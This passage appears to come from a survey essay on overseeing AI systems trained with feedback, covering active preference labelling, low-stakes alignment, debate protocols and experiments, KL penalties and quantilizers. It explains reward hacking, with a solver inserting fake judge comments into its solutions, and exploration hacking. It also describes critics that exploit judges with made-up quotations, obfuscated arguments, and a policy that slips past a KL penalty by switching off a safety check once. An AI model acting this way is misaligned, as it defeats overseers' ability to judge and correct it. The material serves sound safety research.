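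Two papers from 2026 give conflicting advice on which pairs of answers to label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) favor near-ties. They want a reward model that picks the better answer in every pair of a fixed pool. Suppose the model estimates that one answer beats another by 3 points, give or take 2. The same answer wins throughout that range. If the estimate for a second pair is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could win. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty and selects the pair with the higher result for labeling. Here it selects the second pair, which scores 0.3, over the first, which scores −1.

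They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, d pairs have nothing in common with each other, and all but one have a clear winner. In the remaining pair, the true difference is only g. A method that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs on the order of d/g² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/g². With 100 pairs and g = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

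*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. The researchers had 30 existing language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to predict the quality of each answer, and picked one that looked good and one that looked bad. Another language model then judged the pair. Training on these pairs matched or beat standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The table shows how much each way of choosing pairs improved a model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a separate test.

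| How to choose the pair | Gain for the trained model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random when training the model directly, but not when training a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues think that comparing two good answers gives a weak, noisy signal, while comparing a good answer with a bad one shows clearly what to aim for.

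Part of the conflict comes from different goals. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, and they leave open how much this improves the language model trained on the result. But large gaps also produced the best reward models in the table, so the goals don't explain everything. Melikidze and colleagues did not test Zhao and Jun's rule, and their uncertainty method differs from it, so we can't tell from the table which is better.

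This disagreement matters less than it might seem for unfamiliar behavior, because both methods choose from existing answers. Zhao and Jun's pool is fixed from the start. Thirty models produce more variety than one, but reinforcement learning may still lead to answers that none of them would write. Both methods mainly reduce the number of labels needed. A developer could use the spare labeling effort on stranger behavior, but would need another way to find it.

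Kim and colleagues propose a theoretical method that draws half of the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. The developer calculates this distribution in advance so that it covers every relevant feature of the possible responses. The number of labels needed no longer depends on G, and two rounds are enough. Because the second half doesn't come from the policy, it can include responses that the policy almost never gives. But the developer has to know which features determine people's preferences, and nobody has a complete list of these for a language model.

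### When late feedback is good enough

On-policy feedback always arrives after the behavior. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, describes when this is acceptable in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much and only the system's average behavior over a long period counts. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, people can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

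His formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of the aligned system's by no more than the order of

ρ × k × √T

Here T is the total number of decisions. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before feedback on one of them can change its behavior. The stakes, ρ, are the most that a single decision can matter, assuming the system behaves well from then on.

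Suppose that a coding agent's worst patch costs $10 more than its best, that the company retrains the agent with a delay of 100 patches, and that the agent writes a million patches. Ignoring the constant, the shortfall is at most 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per patch. After 100 million patches, the total is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per patch. But if a single patch could destroy a database worth $1 billion, the bound for a million patches becomes $100 trillion, which is too large to be useful.

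The square root comes from a standard result about online learning, in which a system repeatedly makes a decision, learns the resulting loss and adjusts slightly. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), the total shortfall grows with √T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them Christiano offers an argument rather than a proof. He reasons that if training can't find the best possible network, it can't find the best aligned network either, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. He expects a similar bound to hold for that comparison.

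The argument also assumes a perfect objective, which for human feedback means correct labels. The low-stakes condition addresses the problem of late labels but not wrong ones. Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe when people can't tell what the system is doing, because things could get worse through thousands of small decisions that no one understands well enough to correct.

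Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider whether an AI company could meet the condition on purpose. They imagine an agent that does AI research in a data center with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data center. Training continues throughout. They think this setup is plausibly low-stakes if the isolation is secure and the agent isn't extremely superhuman.

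In many uses of AI, some errors can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every error is recoverable. Their own guarantee drops this assumption but requires that the agent can ask for help. DAgger's bound also depends on errors being recoverable, and it becomes useless when one action can ruin the rest of the task. In the racing experiment, the early policies could fall any number of times because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, which would not happen with a real car.

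### Behavior that the policy never tries

On-policy sampling produces no labels for behavior the policy never tries during training. A KL penalty can make these gaps unavoidable. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty with weight β gives each response at most e^(1/β) times its original probability. With β = 0.1, a response that starts at one in a billion can rise to at most about one in 45,000, and a response that starts at zero stays at zero.

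This limit lets Wu and colleagues prove that a developer can learn efficiently by sampling from the policy that currently looks best, with no special effort to explore. The best policy can't depend heavily on responses that the reference policy almost never gives, so the developer would gain little by looking for them. The proof supports on-policy feedback, but only for a goal that already rules out very unfamiliar behavior.

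A capable model might also deliberately avoid strategies that would earn high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues discuss this behavior, called "exploration hacking," and suggest several ways to detect it, but they do not yet know how to guarantee that a model has explored enough.

Go shows that a policy can leave important gaps even when its feedback is perfect. In 2022 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo, a program stronger than the AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training games changed as it improved. The rules decided who won each game, so the feedback didn't depend on human judgment.

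In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, and then to surround the ring slowly. KataGo rated such groups as almost impossible to capture until it was too late to save them. The adversary won 96% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although training it took only 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's play and then beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help.

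Such positions are rare in human games, and KataGo presumably did not reach them often enough in self-play to correct the mistake, because neither side had learned to aim for them. The mistake did no harm while KataGo played itself, but it became a weakness when an opponent could steer the game into those positions. A user with an unusual request can similarly steer a chatbot away from what it did in training.

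Asking about cases where several models disagree might not have exposed the problem either, because the models could all have wrongly agreed that a ring was safe. Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in other Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art. The adversary beat Leela Zero in 6% of games and ELF OpenGo in 4% without any practice against them, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero himself.

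The reward models in an ensemble usually have even more in common. The three in the 2017 experiments were trained on overlapping samples of the same comparisons, and Melikidze and colleagues' models shared most of a single network. If the labels never include strategy C, each model has to extrapolate C's value from A and B, and they may all extrapolate the same way.

Developers can search for such gaps, as the adversary did, and collect feedback on what they find. This is probably the most natural extension of the first view, but it may take many rounds. The adversary first found a different trick, which made KataGo pass and end the game too early. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule and resumed training, and the adversary then found the ring attack. As of July 2023, neither the researchers nor KataGo's lead developer had managed to fix the ring attack, even though the adversary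 could reliably produce the positions.

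## Second view: use debate to help people judge unfamiliar behavior

On-policy feedback corrected the reward model's mistake about strategy C because the graders could see that C breaks the program. Suppose they can't see this, because the error message is gone and the tests pass, and they prefer C to A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these verdicts scores C about 1.4 points above A. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 80% estimate from 4 percentage points to 0.4 percentage points, but this only makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer. Active querying doesn't solve the problem either, because the grader still has to judge whichever repair the developer picks.

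*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help a judge needs. Tasks that people can demonstrate are the easiest, followed by tasks that they can judge but not demonstrate, like the backflip. Behaviors that people can't understand unaided are harder still, as are answers with flaws too subtle for them to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but its objections may be wrong too, so something has to look for flaws in those objections, and so on.

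The critic therefore needs to be about as capable as the system it criticizes. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any amateur. An amateur can't tell whether one of its moves is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, the first copy can reply, and at the end of the game the amateur only has to count the score.

### How a debate works

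Irving and colleagues propose to train language models on a similar game:

1. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question, such as what to do in some situation.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
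5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes winning statements more likely.

After training, the developer can use the answers from step 2 without holding the debate. A reward model can also replace the judge in most debates, though it then has to extrapolate to debates unlike any that people judged.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. A coding system proposes a large change to a program. Suppose the change reorganizes the program in a way that no reviewer has seen before. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system works through the function step by step on that input and gets the right value. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the system says.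 The system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's servers run a different version than the one documented.

The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the new design. The verdict doesn't directly show whether the rest of the change is good, but it is informative because each debater had every reason to steer toward its strongest point. If the critic had known of a worse fault, it should have raised that one. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by Sam Bowman, describes the same aim, that every answer people rely on should rest on something a person fully understood.

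Judges shouldn't end a debate just because they feel sure. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better because it's warmer, until the first debater says that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have felt confident and been wrong. The debate should end when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

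Without a critic, the judge has to find the weak point alone. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes how a person might verify one model's claim through many small checks, allowing for human mistakes. In its example, an organizer checks that a conference schedule has no conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, the organizer has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one. If the organizer also gets 1% of checks wrong, a perfect schedule passes all 190 only about 15% of the time. A good critic would name the broken requirement, so the organizer would need only one check.

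The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as an empirical question for each kind of task. Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate might rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

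### The complexity result

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can only run checks whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single system presents an answer with its evidence, this judge can handle the class of questions called NP, where the evidence is quick to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters the same judge can handle all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

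Counting the prime numbers up to a trillion shows how this works. One debater, Alice, states a total and a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The other debater, Bob, names the half he says is wrong, and Alice splits it again. After 40 halvings, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can always lead Alice to a false claim about a single number if she lied about the total, but not if she told the truth.

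This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check. The judge's procedure also defines the right answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out wrong answers that come from mistaken human judgment. It proves that honest play wins, but not that training will produce it. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people.

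In their own small experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge recognized the digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels chosen at random. The dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. When it didn't have to, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could lie about what a pixel looked like, but debaters who use words can lie about what they describe.

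### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this an obfuscated argument. They tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several other faults in the rules, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

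Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime factors to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

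Under the original rules, Bob has to pick one range to dispute, and he has a one in ten chance of picking the one that contains the factor. Alice then splits that range into ten more, and after three rounds his chance is one in a thousand. The judge sees Bob fail to find an error and declares Alice the winner, although Bob was right. A system that proposes unfamiliar plans could win the same way, with an argument so long and intricate that no critic can find the step that fails.

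One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest side can win under this rule with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short.

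In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains an amount equal to his error if she is right about the direction and loses that amount if she is wrong.

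Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. One time in ten the range contains the factor, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

To do better, she would have to know where the factor is. She also gets an opening reward based on how likely Bob thinks her main claim is. Bob has run the quick test and knows that x isn't prime, so that reward is also close to zero. The full protocol repeats the exchange over several levels, and human judgment decides only the last level.

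Bob can also make an honest argument look unlikely by expressing a little doubt about each of the many smaller claims it depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for stable arguments, and they measure stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. In one of their examples, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so in the worst case a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the proof fail.

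The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it may rule out some of the most valuable unfamiliar behavior, such as a new design that works only because every part of it is right. The method can also take a lot of computation, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims. By the paper's formula, going from two claims per step to ten makes his computation about 84 million times larger. The July 2026 revision corrects an earlier version of the main theorem, which was wrong because of how it defined stability.

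### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues ask what else a company would have to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers the isolated AI research agent from the previous section and makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, where neither could gain much from any change of strategy.
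2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the system.
4. The setting is low-stakes enough to tolerate that many errors.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which a judge rules on every possible argument and counterargument. Debate should reach the same verdict by following a single line of argument. But even the full process could go wrong. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which idea is promising, comes from seeing many examples and is hard to defend step by step. A debater could also change what a word means between parts of an argument, and judges who see only one part would miss it. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good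 enough human judgments to be among the hardest parts.

The first claim needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that training has not left highly rewarded strategies untried. If the critic never tries the objection that would win, both debaters can stop improving and training can look finished. The judge can't weigh an objection that nobody raises, so a bad plan would keep earning reward. A model might also hold back during training, as the previous section mentioned. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a "major gap" in their case.

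One test they suggest is to freeze the proposer and continue training its opponent. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that training didn't stop too early. The Go adversary exposed KataGo's weakness in much the same way. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of the argument, though they expect better ones could.

### Training a model with debate

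Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model replaces the human judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

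Without debate, the model wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. With debate, the same model also played a critic, writing a critique of the solution for the judge to consider. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

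Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the results after the peak matter more than this small two-point gain. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it, even as the reward kept rising. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than a two-point gain implies.

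The model trained without debate learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with debate didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

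The critic needed limits too. In early runs without them, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The researchers began penalizing critiques that went over a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training with debate will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A critic may be able to explain an algebra mistake in 150 words but may need more to explain what is wrong with an unfamiliar plan.

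To make judging harder, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited it to fewer than 50 words. A critique alone then helped less, but letting the solver reply to it brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the normal judge. This supports the idea that debate can make up for a weak judge. But in the debates themselves, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered with bold type and capital letters.

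In another test, the researchers gave the critic the correct verdicts during training. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. So even a critic that can identify what is wrong with a plan may fail to convince a judge of it.

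### When a critic helps the judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge picked a statement before and after the debate.

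The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single advocate argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages imply that 92 people judged the main debates and 53 ended up with the right answer. Random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. Because the group started below 50%, guessing again at random would also have improved its score. The rise within the group is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that people can reliably find the truth this way. When the researchers combined several people's judgments and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

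AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows several of them, without any false beliefs added to their instructions, next to the human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

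Among the AI judges in the table, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger models probably knew many of these facts from their training, so debate gave them little new information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) found a more specific condition for success. The study used debate to produce reward labels, meaning verdicts on whether a stronger model's answer was correct, for 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers.

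Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad answers. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's objection. In the cases the researchers reviewed, one of these judges checked answers for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In all five pairs, a better critic and a judge that checked its claims appeared together or not at all, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

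Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one answer, one critique and one verdict may be enough for labeling, but they didn't train a model on these labels. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a reply to the critique did help when the judge was very weak, so rebuttals may matter more in training.

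Judges' mistakes may also do damage out of proportion to their number. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts as proof, which earlier theory mostly assumed they already knew. The debaters answer a series of questions and see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the true answer. For some problems, debaters that try to beat each other can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes.

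Lechner and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number d above 1, there is a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, they make at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 10 and 20 wrong verdicts, this bound is about 200 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, 20 wrong labels would add only somewhat more than 20 mistakes. These problems are specially constructed, and wrong verdicts may do less harm on real tasks. But debate would need a nearly perfect judge on problems like these, and human judges who are right 57.6% of the time are far from that.

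### From known answers to unfamiliar behavior

All three experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. The judges could also use what they already knew. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, and the trained model's best score was only eight points higher. Someone judging a plan that nobody has tried may have no independent way to reach the answer, and the system may be much further ahead of them. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot when a question has no clear right answer.

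The experiments still support part of the case for debate. They show that a critic can expose errors that a weaker judge would miss, and that this can keep a model from learning to fool the judge. The solution doesn't have to be familiar, as long as the dispute comes down to a step that the judge can check. An odd mathematical method and a textbook method can both fail because of the same kind of algebra mistake. Debate may not expose the flaw in a plan that would slowly damage an ecosystem, because no single step may look wrong and neither debater may know what will happen. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified.

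Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether debate is likely to help, by testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting bad answers. But this test also needs cases with known answers. For unfamiliar behavior, a developer would have to assume that the critic's advantage on familiar cases carries over.

Debate also starts only after a system has proposed something. It can improve an unreliable label, but it produces no label for a strategy that the policy never tries, so it still depends on the sampling and search methods of the first view. For a system that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest debating each action during training. A developer who also did this during use could stop a bad plan before the system carried it out, rather than waiting to see how it turned out.

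That works only if the critic can detect the flaw. Self-play didn't expose KataGo's weakness to the ring attack. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic were also the same model with different instructions, so the critic may miss the same flaws as the solver. Training the critic as a separate model might help, but Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory needed.

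## Third view: keep the system close to behavior people perform or can foresee

If a developer can't rely on graders or critics to notice a bad strategy, another option is to keep the system from adopting strategies that people don't use or can't follow, though this also rules out some good ones.

The best argument for accepting that loss is that familiar behavior includes precautions nobody wrote down. A company that asks for a faster website doesn't tell the programmer not to delete customer records to save space, because programmers hardly ever do that. An agent that stays close to what programmers do will hardly ever do it either, even if no label or instruction covers the case. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the assumption behind this argument, which is that the demonstrations must show any requirement the designer leaves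 out of the stated goal. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, add that people keep most truly devastating events very unlikely, so if they never do something, they may have an extremely good reason.

A system that leaves familiar behavior loses these safeguards, and reinforcement learning then favors whatever the reward model overrates. A new strategy might save the company some money if it works, but destroy data that nobody can restore if it fails. This approach doesn't require the developer to know in advance what the harm would look like, whereas the first two views depend on someone recognizing it in samples of behavior or during a debate.

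### How much a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty is the usual way to keep a language model near familiar behavior. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the new policy always takes it. The divergence is

ln(1/0.0001) = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats

If β is 0.1, this lowers the policy's reward by 0.92 points. Doing something equally unusual at each of 100 steps would lower it by 92 points. But one unusual step may be enough. A coding agent could switch off a safety check at the start of a task and then work the way the reference policy would work with the check off. Over a task of 10,000 tokens, the 9.2 nats average out to less than 0.001 nats per token, which looks like almost no change.

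The policy also doesn't have to take the action every time. With a total budget of 10 nats, it can take a one-in-a-billion action about 52% of the time.

The penalty does at least rule out any action that the reference policy never takes. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider KL divergence a better measure than total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. Under a limit on total variation distance, a policy could give 1% probability to an action that the reference policy never takes. They prove that only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability under such a limit, and these are the actions a developer with a faulty reward model should worry about.

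Distance from the reference policy is still a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. Dai and colleagues found that a reward model did badly on responses with unsupported tokens, meaning tokens that its training data made very unlikely in context, so they designed a method that penalizes only those tokens. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, a token with essentially no predicted probability gets the lowest possible value, and all other tokens keep their usual value. True reward, as measured by a gold model, kept rising even at divergences beyond the point where KL-penalized policies had begun to over-optimize. However, the method only checks for tokens that are unfamiliar in context, so it could miss a dangerous new plan written entirely in ordinary words.

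### Choosing among the better familiar actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions, such as how often people take each one, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top share q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and within that group common actions are still more likely to be chosen than rare ones.

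In the earlier example, a reward model gave repair strategies A, B and C scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but C was worthless. Suppose programmers choose A 60% of the time, B 39.5% and C 0.5%. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of these choices by score, which consists of C's 0.5% and 9.5 percentage points of B. It therefore picks C 5% of the time and B 95%.

| q | Chance of picking C | Average score | Average true value |
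|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5% | 0.681 | 0.676 |
| 0.4 | 1.25% | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The guarantee holds because a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as people are to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times what people's own behavior would cause. If programmers' repairs cause an average of $5 in damage that the score doesn't measure, a 0.1-quantilizer's repairs cause at most $50 on average, even if the developer doesn't know which repairs do the damage.

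A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't matter how badly the reward model overrates C. But with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy picks C about 7% of the time, and would pick it more than 99.9% of the time if the reward model scored C at 2 instead of 1. The 0.1-quantilizer would pick C 5% of the time in both cases.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. But the result depends on what the score leaves out. Carey shows that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the score may overstate an action's value by any amount but understate it by only a limited amount. If only the overstatement is limited, pure imitation or pure optimization has a better one. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that even when Carey's conditions for quantilizers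 hold, quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average, like strategy B here.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, people demonstrated how to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the reward measured only how far it leaned forward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which copied the higher-scoring demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. In theory, quantilizers should have done best in a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. These quantilizers were approximate because they learned from a limited number of recordings.

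Long tasks are harder. If a system quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely, and one of ten steps up to 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the developer then needs a distribution of whole plans that people would carry out. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of starting distribution.

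### When the reference policy is a guess about people

So far, the starting distribution has described what people do. A language model's reference policy only predicts what people would write, and this difference matters most in new situations.

Suppose a company's programmers would never delete the logs after a security breach. The imitator's training data contains no breaches, so it gives that action a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is sensible, because the data isn't enough to rule the action out. The penalty measures a policy's divergence from the imitator, which is 9.2 nats for a policy that always deletes the logs. The same policy's divergence from the programmers would be infinite.

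Imitation training does little to correct this. It penalizes the imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but only slightly for giving a low probability to something they never do. Cohen and colleagues show that the people and the new policy can both be very close to the imitator while the new policy is infinitely far from the people.

Their main argument concerns an idealized imitator. It considers every computer program that might describe how people act, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that the data contradict. For every program that predicts how people act, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until event E happens, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two programs, so the longer one loses weight only for its extra length. After E, a policy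 that follows the longer program incurs a one-time penalty for that length and can then pursue reward with almost no further penalty.

Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. Let v be any expected reward below the highest one possible. When an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy that earns more than v and whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / ln 2

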